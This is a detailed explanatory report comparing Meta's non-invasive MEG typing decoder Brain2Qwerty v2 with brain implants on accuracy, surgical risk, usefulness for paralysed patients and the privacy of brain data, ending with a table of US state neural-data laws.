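Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed the same man for nearly two years. He used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, and kept a full-time job. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with about six with his previous device, a mouse controlled by head movements. His carers took about 20 minutes to set up the equipment each day, and he could then use it for up to 19 hours.

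In the study's tests he repeated sentences from a screen, and the newest decoder got 99.2 percent of the words right. In everyday conversation, he rated 53 percent of his sentences as decoded exactly right and corrected another 13 percent himself. These sentences averaged almost 11 words, so more than 90 percent of them would have been perfect at 99.2 percent word accuracy. The share was lower because he used older decoders for most of the period, was sometimes tired, and often ran several sentences together. Card and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy was less consistent in conversation than in tests. Brain2Qwerty was scored only on sentences that its researchers supplied, so its scores may also overstate its accuracy in conversation.

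### The systems side by side

| System | Users | Task and vocabulary | Live? | Words a minute | WER | Calibration | Electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant (2021) | 1, spinal cord injury | Imagined handwriting, any words | Yes | 18 | Below 6% of characters | Daily | In the cortex |
| Stanford speech implant (2023) | 1, ALS | Attempted speech, 125,000 words | Yes | 62 | 23.8% | Hundreds of sentences a day | In the cortex |
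| UCSF speech implant (2023) | 1, stroke | Attempted speech, about 1,000 words | Yes | 78 | 25% (median) | Less than two weeks of training | On the cortex |
| UC Davis speech implant (2024) | 1, ALS | Attempted speech, 125,000 words | Yes | 32 | 2.5% | About 2 hours for a WER of 10% | In the cortex |
| Typing implant (2026) | 2, ALS and spinal cord injury | Attempted typing, any words | Yes | Up to 22 | 1.6% (faster user) | At least 30 sentences | In the cortex |
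| UC Davis speech implant (2026) | Same man as in 2024 | Attempted speech, 125,000 words | Yes | 31 in the most accurate tests, 56 at home | 0.8% in tests | 0 to 20 sentences a day | In the cortex |
| Brain2Qwerty v2 (2026) | 9, all healthy | Physical typing, any words | No | None measured | 39% on average, 22% for the best person | About 10 hours each | None (no surgery) |

Several figures in the table aren't comparable. Brain2Qwerty has no decoding speed of its own, because its volunteers typed at their normal pace and the computer decoded the recordings later. The handwriting implant's error rate counts characters, and a character error rate of 6 percent would usually mean a considerably higher word error rate. Brain2Qwerty's ten hours are its whole training set, while the typing implant's 30 sentences are the smallest amount that worked. The difference in users matters most, because Brain2Qwerty's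 volunteers made real finger movements and nobody has tested it on people who can only attempt them.

### Why electrodes next to neurons record more

An electrode inside the cortex can detect the electrical spikes of individual neurons within roughly a tenth of a millimetre. Each spike changes the voltage in the fluid around the cell for about a millisecond. The typing implant's electrodes are 1.5 millimetres long, and its software counts the detected spikes every 10 milliseconds.

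MEG can't detect these spikes and relies on the slower, combined currents of many cells. The typing implant uses activity between 250 and 5,000 cycles a second, whereas the first Brain2Qwerty discarded everything above 20.

Distance also mixes the signals. Suppose two groups of cells, each active for a different finger movement, are 2 millimetres apart, and the signal weakens with the square of the distance. A sensor 40 millimetres from the nearer group is at most 42 millimetres from the other, so it receives the nearer group at most about 10 percent more strongly (42² / 40² ≈ 1.10) and records the sum of the two. An implanted electrode 0.1 millimetres from one group and 2 millimetres from the other receives the nearer group 400 times as strongly (2² / 0.1²). The real geometry is more complicated, but this is why an implant can distinguish small groups of cells that MEG blends together.

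Adding MEG sensors doesn't solve the problem, because neighbouring sensors pick up nearly the same mixture of signals. The Decoder reports that Brain2Qwerty v2 performed almost as well with half its sensors.

T18's recordings show how much detail the electrodes capture. At one electrode on the right side of his brain, activity rose when he tried to move his left hand and fell when he tried to move his right. A network using signals from all six arrays distinguished the 30 finger movements and rest with 94 percent accuracy. The first Brain2Qwerty's convolutional module, which also handles one key press at a time, identified about half of the correctly typed characters. But T18 made each movement separately, after a cue, which is easier to decode than fluent typing. Signal quality therefore explains only part of the difference in accuracy.

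MEG does have the physical advantage of covering the whole head. An implanted array covers only a few millimetres of cortex, and surgeons can't easily move it if they chose a poor location.

### The risks and limits of surgery

Implanting electrodes requires opening the skull, which risks bleeding and infection. The implants in the typing and UC Davis studies also have wires that pass through the skin to a connector on the head, leaving a permanent opening where bacteria can enter.

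The best safety figures come from BrainGate, the American research consortium whose clinical trial includes T17, T18 and the UC Davis participant. In 2023 its researchers reported on 14 people who had lived with implants for a combined 12,203 days, or about 33 years. They counted 68 harmful events related to the device, six of them serious. The most common was irritated skin around the connector. There were no infections inside the skull, and no one died or became permanently more disabled because of the device.

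These results are encouraging, but 14 people are too few to rule out rare, serious complications. If 19 percent of patients developed a brain infection, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none among 14 (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05). The true risk is probably far lower, but confirming that would take hundreds of patients. For a healthy person, or someone who communicates adequately with an eye tracker, even a small risk of serious harm could outweigh the benefit of faster typing.

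Implants can also lose signal over the years as scar tissue forms around the electrodes or the materials break down. But in the UC Davis participant, more than 90 percent of the electrodes on each of the implant's four arrays were still detecting spikes after 19 months. This is one person's experience, so it may not be typical.

A shorter-term problem is that the signals change slightly from day to day. Daniel Rubin, the senior author of the typing study, compared the implant to a musical instrument that "you have to tune" each day. However, ScienceBlog reports that T18's decoder stayed usable for about a week without recalibration. The UC Davis system recalibrates itself in the background while the man talks, but its computers fill a wheeled cart, so he can't use it outside his home.

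Meta argues in its announcement that invasive procedures are "difficult to scale", and the small number of users supports this. Each speech result in the table comes from one person, and the typing result comes from two, so these error rates may not be typical of other patients.

### Neuralink

Neuralink, the company Elon Musk co-founded, is the best-known developer of implants. Its device has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads and transmits wirelessly, so no wires pass through the skin. In January 2024, a man with a spinal cord injury became the first person to receive the device, which he used to control a computer cursor.

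In May 2024 the company announced that he had reached 8 bits a second, a measure of how quickly and accurately he selected targets on a screen. It also said that some of the threads had slipped out of his brain in the weeks after surgery, leaving fewer working electrodes. Both reports came from the company rather than a journal. The UC Davis participant's published rate is 2.9 bits a second, but his electrodes are in a speech area. The score also depends heavily on the test, and his fell to 1.7 when he chose from 36 large tiles instead of 196 small ones.

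Cursor control can't be compared directly with Brain2Qwerty's WER, because someone who moves a cursor to each letter can see and correct every mistake. The final text may be perfect even if the signal is noisy, but writing this way is slower. Decoding speech or text is a separate task. In May 2025, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had granted its speech device "breakthrough" status, which speeds up a device's review but doesn't measure its accuracy.

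According to Scientific American, some of the typing study's authors consult for and receive research funding from companies developing implants, including Neuralink, Paradromics and Synchron.

### Is the accuracy "previously exclusive" to surgery?

Meta says Brain2Qwerty v2 approaches accuracy "previously exclusive to techniques that require brain surgery". In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues make a similar claim but also describe non-invasive methods as "still lagging behind".

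The claim is strongest against the speech implants of 2023. The best Brain2Qwerty volunteer had a word error rate of 22 percent, slightly lower than Stanford's 23.8 and UCSF's 25, though those results were almost three years old when Meta made its announcement. Brain2Qwerty's average of 39 percent is much worse than both. It is also worse than the 26 percent that Chang's group published in 2021 for a man who could no longer speak, although that system had a vocabulary of only 50 words.

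Brain2Qwerty v2 only partly matches even the 2023 implants. They worked in real time, at 62 and 78 words a minute, for people who couldn't speak intelligibly, whereas Brain2Qwerty decoded stored recordings of healthy typists. Its 22 percent is also the best of nine scores, while each implant study had only one participant.

Brain2Qwerty is further behind implants that decode hand movements. The 2021 handwriting implant had a character error rate below 6 percent in live use, compared with 31 percent for Brain2Qwerty v2's finished sentences.

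The 2023 error rates also reflect the software of the time. Researchers in a competition have since decoded stored recordings from the Stanford participant with better networks. Yizi Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Brain2Qwerty, achieved a WER of 5.1 percent on those recordings and 1.8 percent on the UC Davis participant's. They combined several copies of their network to get these results, but single copies still achieved 6.4 and 4.1 percent. Like Brain2Qwerty, their network uses the whole recording of a sentence, so these offline scores are a fairer comparison for Meta's 39 percent than the live scores are.

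The implants have the advantage of more data per person in this comparison. The datasets from the two implant participants contain about 12,100 and 10,900 sentences, four to five times as many as each Brain2Qwerty volunteer typed, so this may explain part of the gap. It can't be the main explanation, because the typing implant needed so few calibration sentences.

Yizi Zhang and colleagues also found that an n-gram model worked better than an LLM that wrote the sentences itself. The LLM had WERs of 10.2 and 7.8 percent on the two datasets. In Brain2Qwerty v2, the LLM did better than the n-gram model. The results probably differ because a clear signal needs only light correction, so an LLM that is free to rewrite the sentence adds more errors than it fixes.

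Meta's claim is therefore defensible only in a narrow, historical sense. For one volunteer, in offline tests, Brain2Qwerty v2 reached a word error rate that large-vocabulary speech decoders had previously achieved only with implants. Surgical systems already had much lower error rates by 2024, and Card and colleagues published their result of 99.2 percent word accuracy two weeks before Meta's announcement.

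## Could it work for people who cannot speak or type?

All published Brain2Qwerty results come from healthy volunteers who pressed real keys. The Next Web calls typing "the one thing its intended users cannot do". This is a serious obstacle, but paralysed people with implants have already trained typing decoders without moving their fingers. To do the same without surgery, MEG would have to detect attempted finger movements. To be useful, the system would also have to work better than the communication aids these people already have.

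### Who might benefit

In its announcement, Meta mentions millions of people whose brain lesions prevent them from communicating. Their conditions affect the brain signals for typing in very different ways.

People who have lost their speech but can still use their hands have the healthiest typing signals, yet they need a decoder least because they can type on a phone that reads the words aloud. They include people who have lost their larynx to cancer and many people in the early stages of the form of ALS that begins in the mouth and throat. The Next Web suggests that people with limited mobility might benefit. The best candidates would be people whose hands are too weak or unsteady for a keyboard but whose motor cortex still works normally.

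ALS destroys nerve cells in the motor cortex as well as the spinal cord, so typing signals may fade as the disease progresses. They can last a long time, as they have in T17, the typing-implant user with ALS, who can move little except his eyes. But in 2024 Mariska Vansteensel and colleagues in Utrecht described a woman with ALS who communicated at home for seven years through electrodes on the surface of her brain, until the system became unreliable. The implant had no detectable fault, but her brain signals had weakened and scans showed her brain had shrunk. Such losses could affect MEG sooner than an electrode inside the cortex, because MEG needs tens of thousands of neurons to be active together, while the electrode needs only a few active neurons nearby.

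People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but have lost nearly all voluntary movement. *Optimal sensor set for MEG-based spontaneous and intended speech decoding* distinguishes those who can still signal with their eyes or eyelids from those who are completely locked in and have no reliable movement left. If a brainstem stroke is the cause, the damage lies below the cortex. The cortex can still produce commands, even though they never reach the muscles, so the brain signals for typing are likely to survive.

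They are much less certain in someone whom ALS has left completely locked in. In 2022 Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues reported on such a man with electrodes in his motor cortex. Attempted movements did not give him reliable control, so the researchers taught him to raise or lower the activity of his neurons, using a tone that tracked it as feedback. He chose letters this way at about one character a minute. If electrodes inside the cortex couldn't give this man fluent typing, MEG is unlikely to do so for someone in the same condition.

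Brain2Qwerty is least suited to people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Roughly a third of people who have a stroke develop it, and people with aphasia probably make up a large share of Meta's "millions". The brain signals that control their fingers may be intact, although a stroke in the left side of the brain often weakens the right hand too. But they have trouble finding, ordering or spelling words, so even a perfect typing decoder would reproduce their errors. An LLM could turn the faulty text into a fluent sentence, but that sentence might not match what the person meant, and the person might not be able to read it well enough to reject it.

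Some people also can't imagine moving their fingers, as ScienceBlog points out in its article on the typing implant, so no decoder based on attempted typing would help them.

### Training without a keyboard

Brain2Qwerty learns from brain recordings paired with known text. People who can't press keys can't supply these pairs in the usual way. Lévy and colleagues think their method may suit people with degenerative diseases who can still move. For people who are completely locked in, they propose either an imagined typing task or a decoder that works across people.

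The second version makes the first of these proposals more practical because its training requires only the text of each sentence, not the time of each key press. Researchers could play a sentence, ask the person to try to type it, and use that sentence as the correct answer. Users of the typing implant do something similar. In the study by Hashimoto and colleagues, T18, the implant's other user, copied sentences from a screen although he was new to touch-typing.

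Without a keyboard log, nobody can tell whether the person skipped a letter or lost their place. Even the skilled typists in the first study made mistakes in most sentences. The second version is trained as if its training text were correct, so too many unnoticed mistakes would teach the encoder to match signals with the wrong letters.

The recordings would also take much longer. T17 types at up to 47 characters a minute. At that speed, a sentence of 38 characters, the average in the first study, takes 49 seconds. The 2,400 sentences that each Brain2Qwerty volunteer typed would take 32 hours, not counting listening and rest. Attempted typing may also be tiring, since *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* describes attempted speech as fatiguing for implant users.

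Slow typing would make the signals from neighbouring letters overlap far less. At 47 characters a minute, the attempted key presses are 1.3 seconds apart, compared with about 0.15 seconds for the healthy volunteers. With less overlap, a decoder might need fewer examples of each letter.

Training on other people's recordings could further reduce the amount needed from each patient. *MEG-XL* describes a network designed for paralysed patients who can't provide long training recordings. After training on many other people, the network needed about one hour from a new person to match the word-decoding accuracy that ordinary training reached with 50 hours. But this was a test on listeners, and some of the reduction may come from the timing clue in the network's overlapping windows, so the same reduction can't be assumed for typing.

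Someone with ALS could also record typed sentences early, while their hands still work. Many people with ALS already record their voice for a speech synthesiser to use later. Early typing sessions would have labels as reliable as a healthy volunteer's, and further sessions every few months would show how the signal changes. This can't help after a stroke or spinal cord injury, which happen without warning. It would also require about ten hours in a scanner soon after a devastating diagnosis, for a device that may never be available.

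The input to a decoder trained this way would change once the person could no longer press keys. Some of the signal in real typing may come from the finger moving and feeling the key, neither of which happens when a person only attempts to type. The person would probably still need some sessions of attempted typing, though perhaps far fewer than someone with no earlier recordings.

*Text Without Typing* reports a benefit from training on pooled recordings from nine people, all of whom pressed real keys. Recordings from healthy typists could also be a starting point for decoding sentences from people who can't type, but this result doesn't show whether they would help with a paralysed person's attempted movements.

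Most paralysed people can listen or read in a scanner, which gives another source of data. Recordings like those in *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* could help a network adjust to the shape of a new person's brain and the position of their head. The network wouldn't learn from these recordings how that person's brain produces letters, because understanding a sentence and typing one involve different brain activity.

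### Can MEG detect attempted finger movements?

MEG can detect when paralysed people try to move a hand, at least for large movements. In 2016 Ryohei Fukuma, Takufumi Yanagisawa and colleagues in Osaka recorded severely paralysed patients as they tried to grasp with a paralysed hand or open it. In every patient, the slow part of the MEG signal had a pattern similar to that of a real movement, even though the hand didn't move. The patients could use this signal to control a prosthetic hand in real time.

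Choosing between two movements is far easier than choosing between about 30 keys. *Multidimensional dynamic characterization and decoding of finger movements using magnetoencephalography* reports an experiment with four finger movements. Decoding from the best single frequency band was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The most useful signals were slower than about 4 cycles a second, well within the range that the first Brain2Qwerty kept. The typing implant, by comparison, reached 94 percent with 31 options.

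Brain2Qwerty v2's encoder gets about 72 percent of characters right when people press real keys. It will probably do worse when people attempt the movements but cannot make them, though how much worse is hard to estimate from these results. EEG research gives some reason for caution about imagined movements. In a public benchmark cited by Lévy and colleagues, decoders correctly identified which of four movements people were imagining only 43 percent of the time.

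Researchers could measure the loss with the scanners they already have. Healthy volunteers could type sentences normally in one session, then keep their hands still in another while they attempt or imagine the same key presses. People with a spinal cord injury who can speak would be good first patients, since they could report when they had lost their place. The two users of the typing implant probably couldn't take part, because the metal connectors on their heads would disturb the sensors.

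### A scanner in a shielded room

The 2-million-dollar scanner weighs about half a ton, according to TechRadar's *Meta can turn your thoughts into words typed on a screen*. A hospital can provide the shielded room and liquid helium it requires, but someone who cannot speak or type needs to communicate at home for most of the day, as the UC Davis participant does with his implant.

TechRadar adds that even slight head movements disrupt the signal. When the head shifts inside the rigid helmet, each sensor records a different mixture of brain activity. A healthy volunteer can keep fairly still for an hour, but someone with muscle spasms, a weak neck or a frequent cough may not be able to.

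Medical equipment can also disturb the recording. A ventilator like T17's contains a motor and metal parts, so it would have to stand outside the shielded room or have its own shielding. Pacemakers, drug pumps and some dental work can interfere too. Metal spoiled one healthy volunteer's data in the first study, and such losses would probably be more common among patients.

### Sensors that work at room temperature

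Optically pumped magnetometers (OPMs) could remove several of these obstacles. An OPM contains a small glass cell filled with a vapour of atoms, often rubidium. A laser lines up the atoms, which act like tiny magnets, and the aligned vapour lets most of the light through. A magnetic field tilts the atoms, so they absorb more light, and a detector behind the cell measures the change. The sensor doesn't have to be kept cold. The cell is hot, but insulation keeps the outside comfortable against the skin.

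A helmet of OPMs can fit the wearer's head closely and move with it. A conventional sensor needs a thick layer of insulation between its liquid helium and the scalp. Suppose the active cortex lies 15 millimetres below the scalp, a conventional sensor sits 25 millimetres above it and an OPM 6 millimetres above it. If the field weakens with the square of the distance, the OPM receives a signal about 3.6 times as strong:

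(15 + 25)² / (15 + 6)² = 40² / 21² ≈ 3.6

OPMs also have several times as much internal noise, which cancels much of this gain. They would still record finer spatial detail because they are closer to the brain, which could help distinguish neighbouring fingers.

These sensors still need shielding. The most common type works only when the surrounding field is within a few billionths of a tesla of zero, roughly a ten-thousandth of the Earth's field. A weak field remains even inside a shielded room, and its strength varies slightly from place to place. When the wearer moves, the sensors pick up these variations, which can produce readings far larger than those from the brain. Coils that cancel the remaining field around the wearer reduce the problem, so a patient could move a little during a recording, but only inside the shielded room.

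Road to VR gives Cerca's devices as an example of smaller scanners that work at room temperature. So far, neither Meta in its announcement nor Zhang and colleagues in their abstract reports typing decoded with optically pumped magnetometers (OPMs). *Practical real-time MEG-based neural interfacing with optically pumped magnetometers* describes a live speller that shows OPMs can support communication, but in an easier task. The speller's flickering symbols produce a strong, regular response at the back of the brain, and its eight characters were the ones needed for the word the user had to spell. It didn't have to detect finger movements, and it depended on eye control, which some patients have lost.

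Brain2Qwerty v2 performed almost as well with half its sensors, which is the best evidence that a smaller device might be enough. Neighbouring sensors pick up overlapping signals, and most of the useful signal comes from the motor cortex rather than the whole brain. Some OPMs measure the field in three directions at once, so about 50 of them could supply as many readings as half of a conventional scanner's 306 sensors.

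But the scanner in the first study had three sensors at each of 102 positions. If the second study used the same model, the researchers could have removed half the sensors without leaving any part of the head uncovered. The Decoder doesn't report which sensors they removed or how much accuracy fell. The remaining sensors were also conventional, low-noise ones, so the result shows that a decoder can work with fewer readings, but not whether it can work with readings from OPMs.

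### How fast and accurate would it have to be?

In 2011 Jane Huggins and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a survey of 61 people with ALS. Of those surveyed, 84 percent said they would be satisfied with a brain-computer interface that identified at least 90 percent of commands correctly, and 72 percent with one that produced 15 to 19 letters a minute. Most would therefore accept slow communication, but not frequent mistakes. Brain2Qwerty v2's encoder identifies about 72 percent of characters correctly, well below the accuracy they wanted. Expectations may have risen since implants began to decode whole sentences.

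Speed and accuracy are hard to separate, because correcting mistakes takes time. Suppose a paralysed user types at T17's top speed and the decoder gets 28 percent of sentences entirely right, as it did for its best healthy volunteer. The user takes 49 seconds to type a 38-character sentence and two seconds to check it, and repeats it until it is right. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the speed is:

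38 characters / (51 seconds × 1/0.28) ≈ 12.5 characters a minute

This is slightly slower than the speed in the survey, and it assumes that the decoder works as well with attempted movements as with real ones. If the decoder got only a tenth of the sentences right, the speed would fall to 4.5 characters a minute. Editing single words might be quicker than repeating whole sentences, but the user would need a reliable way to select the words.

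Eye trackers are the main alternative for people who can't use their hands. A camera follows the user's gaze across an on-screen keyboard, and the system selects a letter when the gaze rests on it. The equipment is portable, works after a short calibration and lets the user correct every letter. Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts* describes such devices as slow and frustrating. Some people with advanced ALS can't operate them reliably, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type*. The woman in Utrecht used her implant more and more as she lost the ability to control her eye tracker.

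EEG spellers also need no surgery, but they are tiring. Dolan explains that users have to stare at flickering letters or spend seconds imagining a hand or foot movement for each selection. Physics World's *Mental handwriting brain computer interface turns neural signals into text* gives 60 characters a minute as the best speed for spellers that use flickering letters. For comparison, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives typical speeds for conversation and smartphone typing. The table converts figures given in characters to words, at five characters per word.

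| Method | Words a minute | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Brain2Qwerty v2, calculated above | 2.5 | Assumes the best healthy volunteer's accuracy |
| Mouse controlled by head movements | About 6, for one man with ALS | Needs control of the neck |
| Eye tracker | Roughly 5 to 20 | Needs control of the eyes |
| EEG speller with flickering letters | Up to 12 | Needs a steady gaze; tiring |
| Typing implant | Up to 22 | Surgery |
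| Smartphone | 36 | Needs working hands |
| Speech implants of 2023 | 62 and 78 | Surgery |
| Conversation | 160 | Needs speech |

A non-invasive typing decoder would have to improve a lot to be worth the trouble for someone who can use an eye tracker. It would be more valuable to someone who has lost control of their eyes, but that person would struggle to read the output. A synthetic voice could read each sentence aloud, and the user could accept or reject it with a simple brain signal.

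Avoiding surgery may matter less to patients than to Meta. In the Michigan survey of people with ALS, 84 percent said they would accept a cap of electrodes, 72 percent would accept surgery if they could go home the same day, and 41 percent would accept surgery with a short hospital stay. Many would therefore consider an implant if it worked much better than a device worn outside the skull.

People who can speak but not move their hands already have dictation, which is fast and accurate. They might still want a typing decoder for privacy when other people are in the room. Nature Asia mentions this as an advantage of the typing implant over speech-to-text systems.

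### Patient trials and products

Meta says its research could help patients, but its announcement mentions no product or patient trial. The abstract by Zhang and colleagues describes a "path toward" safe brain-computer interfaces and gives no date. According to The Decoder, the team plans to reach the clinic with portable sensors that work at room temperature. The partnership with the Rothschild hospital foundation in Paris could make it easier to recruit patients if the researchers decide to test the system on them.

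Jean-Rémi King said in 2025 that the effort is "not at all towards products", according to Landes in *Meta's New AI System Translates Brain Activity to Text with 80% Accuracy*. King also told The Decoder that he values such models as a way to understand how the brain works.

Until 2021, Meta, then called Facebook, was developing a head-worn consumer brain-computer interface that would let people communicate by thought. It dropped the project in favour of wristbands, which it said had "a nearer-term path to market", according to The Information. Mark Chevillet, who had led the research on head-worn devices, said consumers were still very far from adopting them.

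In 2025, Meta began selling the wristband with a pair of smart glasses. It picks up the electrical signals that control the muscles of the hand. MIT Media Lab's *Meta's new bracelet reads hand gestures* reports that the company trained its software on more than 6,000 paid volunteers, so a new user doesn't need to calibrate it. The wristband may also help some people whose hands are too weak to press a key, because their muscles can still produce faint signals. For them, it is a far more practical way to type than a brain scanner. It can't help someone whose muscles no longer receive any signal.

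## What does it mean for the privacy of brain data?

Brain recordings create three privacy risks. Someone could decode a person's words against their will. A laboratory or company could reuse recordings that a volunteer gave for a different purpose. And stored recordings could reveal a person's health or identity. Brain2Qwerty v2 adds almost nothing to the first risk today, because it works only on people who sit in a shielded scanner and type. The other two risks are more immediate because they require only recordings that already exist.

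### Decoding someone against their will

Using Brain2Qwerty v2 on an unwilling person would require getting them into a shielded room, keeping their head still and making them type, probably for hours to provide training data. The system relies mainly on brain signals linked to finger movements, so if a person refuses to type, their recordings contain nothing it was trained to recognise. Anyone who could force a person to type could also read the text directly from the keyboard. *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required* calls the privacy implications of such research potentially troubling, but says of the first version that "we aren't going to read minds in the wild anytime soon".

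A person can't block a decoder for heard or imagined language by keeping still. In a 2023 functional MRI study, Jerry Tang's group in Texas tested whether such a decoder needs the person's cooperation. They trained a separate decoder for each of the three participants, using 16 hours of that person's brain recordings.

The researchers first tried decoders trained on other people's recordings. UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People’s Minds* (2023) describes the output as unintelligible, and Smithsonian Magazine quotes the study's finding that these decoders "performed barely above chance". The researchers then asked participants to resist decoders trained on their own recordings. While a story played, they named and imagined animals or silently told themselves a different story. According to NIH, the decoder could no longer reproduce the story they were hearing.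 Francisco Pereira, a scientist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, told Smithsonian Magazine that he didn't expect anyone to use the technique to violate people's privacy.

This is good evidence about the 2023 decoder, but the test was small and the participants, who came from the laboratory itself, were unusually well prepared. One was the senior author, Alexander Huth. Resisting for the length of a story is also easier than resisting for hours. Resistance helps only during the recording, so it can't protect recordings that someone made willingly from a better decoder built later.

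In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) adapted decoders trained on other people to a new participant by matching the participants' brain responses. This overturned what NIH had recently concluded from the earlier experiment, that a decoder could work only for the person it was trained on. The adapted decoders produced text related in meaning to what the new participant heard, even when the researchers had matched the responses using silent films. The new participant still had to lie in a scanner and pay attention, but no longer had to provide many hours of listening.

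Tang had expected the defences to weaken. Medical Xpress' *Brain activity decoder can reveal stories in people's minds* (2023) reports that, when asked what would happen if research overcame them, he called for privacy laws while the technology was still at an early stage and for rules on what such devices may do.

Neither Meta's announcement nor the abstract by Zhang and colleagues mentions a similar test with MEG. The Oxford results on sharing MEG data between listeners do not establish whether a decoder would work on someone who had contributed no recordings. Research on decoding inner speech with MEG is at a much earlier stage. *MegNIST*, a dataset for testing inner-speech decoders, contains one person's recordings for the digits 0 to 9.

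Zhang and colleagues could adapt the Texas experiment for typing by asking volunteers to type one sentence while silently repeating another. If the output matched only the typed sentence, that would be evidence that the system does not reveal silent speech.

An inaccurate decoder can still harm someone. Some of Brain2Qwerty's errors read as fluent sentences, and an interrogator who trusted one could attribute words to a suspect that the suspect never typed or thought.

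### What stored recordings can reveal

Outsiders can already reuse the first study's recordings. Before releasing *DECOMEG*, the BCBL removed material that directly identified the volunteers, such as MRI scans, from which software can reconstruct a face. The dataset still includes the brain signals and logs of what each person typed and when. The typed text reveals nothing private about the volunteers, because the researchers supplied the sentences. The volunteers consented to take part under an ethics protocol that the centre had approved.

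Removing direct identifiers doesn't make the data anonymous. The dataset's documentation lists which code numbers belong to the same person, so that researchers don't count anyone twice, and notes that one volunteer had a metal implant. Someone who knew a participant might recognise them from such details. Typing rhythm also differs from person to person, so it could help identify participants.

The brain signals are even more distinctive. In 2021 Jason da Silva Castanheira and colleagues at McGill University studied MEG recordings from 158 people and found that 30 seconds was enough to tell one person from the others, even weeks later. But to identify a volunteer in *DECOMEG* this way, someone would need a second recording already labeled with that person's name. Few people have had an MEG scan, so the danger is small for now. It would grow if companies began selling wearable brain sensors,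 and volunteers can't change their brain activity the way they would change a leaked password.

Health information is a more likely target. The Center for Cognitive and Computational Neuroscience's *CRCNS* describes a project in Madrid looking for early signs of Alzheimer's disease in MEG. If researchers find reliable signs, they could look for them in recordings made for another purpose. *Mental privacy*, by Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, lists attention, emotion, arousal and sexual orientation among the things that consumer devices can infer from signals at the scalp. Experiments on such inferences usually depend on researchers choosing what people look at or listen to, so they don't establish that anyone could learn the same things from an hour of typing.

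The 35 volunteers' data is also a small part of the brain data that is already public. EEGDash's *open catalog of EEG / MEG datasets* lists 736 datasets from about 40,000 people. Large collections help medical research, but they also make it easier to develop methods that infer private facts.

The licence for *DECOMEG*, Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0, lets anyone copy, share and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source. Because it is mainly a copyright licence, it doesn't forbid users to identify a volunteer or look for signs of disease, though privacy law may. Some research archives require users to sign an agreement not to identify anyone. If a volunteer changed their mind, the BCBL could take the files down, but it couldn't retrieve existing copies or revoke the licence for people who already have one and follow the terms. The hosting site has counted about 1,500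 downloads in a single month.

Such an agreement would make particular sense for the second study. Its recordings are ten times as long per person, so they probably contain more information about each volunteer.

### Does it matter that the developer is Meta?

Meta earns nearly all of its revenue from advertisements, and it uses personal data to target them. Information about how people's brains respond to what they see would be valuable to it. Marcello Ienca, a neuroethicist at the Technical University of Munich, says in Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* that adding neural data "is like giving steroids to the existing data economy". Ienca was discussing consumer devices in general, not Brain2Qwerty. He and Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, worry most that companies could combine brain signals with other data to infer things such as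 a person's mental health or political allegiances.

Meta's record gives people reason to doubt its voluntary promises. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined the company 5 billion dollars after finding that it had broken a 2012 agreement to protect users' data, as the privacy blogger Dissent (2025) recounts. Fortune (2026) lists later settlements of 725 million dollars over Facebook users' privacy and 1.4 billion dollars over biometric data in Texas. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement worth up to 17.1 billion dollars over harm to young users. The privacy group EPIC responded in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that more had to be done about the company's "abusive underlying data practices". None of these cases involved brain recordings, but the 2019 fine is the most relevant because Meta had broken a commitment.

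Meta has been interested in a consumer product since at least 2017, when Facebook was promoting "typing by brain", according to PC Gamer. With its wristband, Meta already has a way to turn laboratory research on nerve signals into a device people wear all day.

Jean-Rémi King's team also built TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain activity instead of measuring it, according to The Decoder. This raises a less obvious concern, because an advertiser could in principle use such a model to estimate how a typical brain would respond to a video without recording any viewers. Meta presents TRIBE v2 as part of its open neuroscience research, and its announcement does not describe any advertising use.

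Meta has a good answer to privacy concerns about the present system. The participants were volunteers, the stated aim is medical, and King has said the work isn't directed at products. The training code is public, so outsiders can check what the system can do. The scanner fills a room, which makes it useless for collecting data from consumers, and Meta has much easier ways to learn what people type in its own apps.

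The privacy question is harder to answer for future devices. Meta's announcement doesn't mention privacy or commit the company to any particular treatment of brain data from such devices. An enforceable promise not to use that data for advertising would restrict little of what Meta does today, because it has no brain-sensing product that could supply data for ads.

Scientific American reports that the Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit in New York, examined the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies in 2024. Nearly all the policies gave the company complete control over users' data, and most allowed the company to sell it. David Lyreskog, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, calls the regulation of these devices "a wild west". The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who has long campaigned for legal protection of brain data, argued in *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical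 Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns* (2025) that legislation for consumer technology was urgent.

### State laws in the United States

By December 2026, at least six US states had passed privacy laws that mention neural data. California's bill passed both chambers with no votes against it, according to *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026). *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four definitions of neural data, which differ more than their similar wording suggests.

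| Law | In force from | What counts as neural data | Does the definition fit MEG recordings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 24-1058 | August 2024 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system that a device can process | Only if someone uses them, or intends to, for identification |
| California SB 1223 | January 2025 | Measurements of either system, but not inferences from non-neural information | Yes, with stricter rules only when a business infers a person's characteristics |
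| Montana SB 163 | October 2025 | Measurements of either system, but not physical effects such as movement | Yes, but the law may bind only companies that handle genetic data |
| Connecticut SB 1295 | July 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system | Yes |
| Delaware HB 380 | January 2027 | On the list of sensitive data | Probably |
| Vermont S.71 | January 2028 | Measurements of the central nervous system | Yes |

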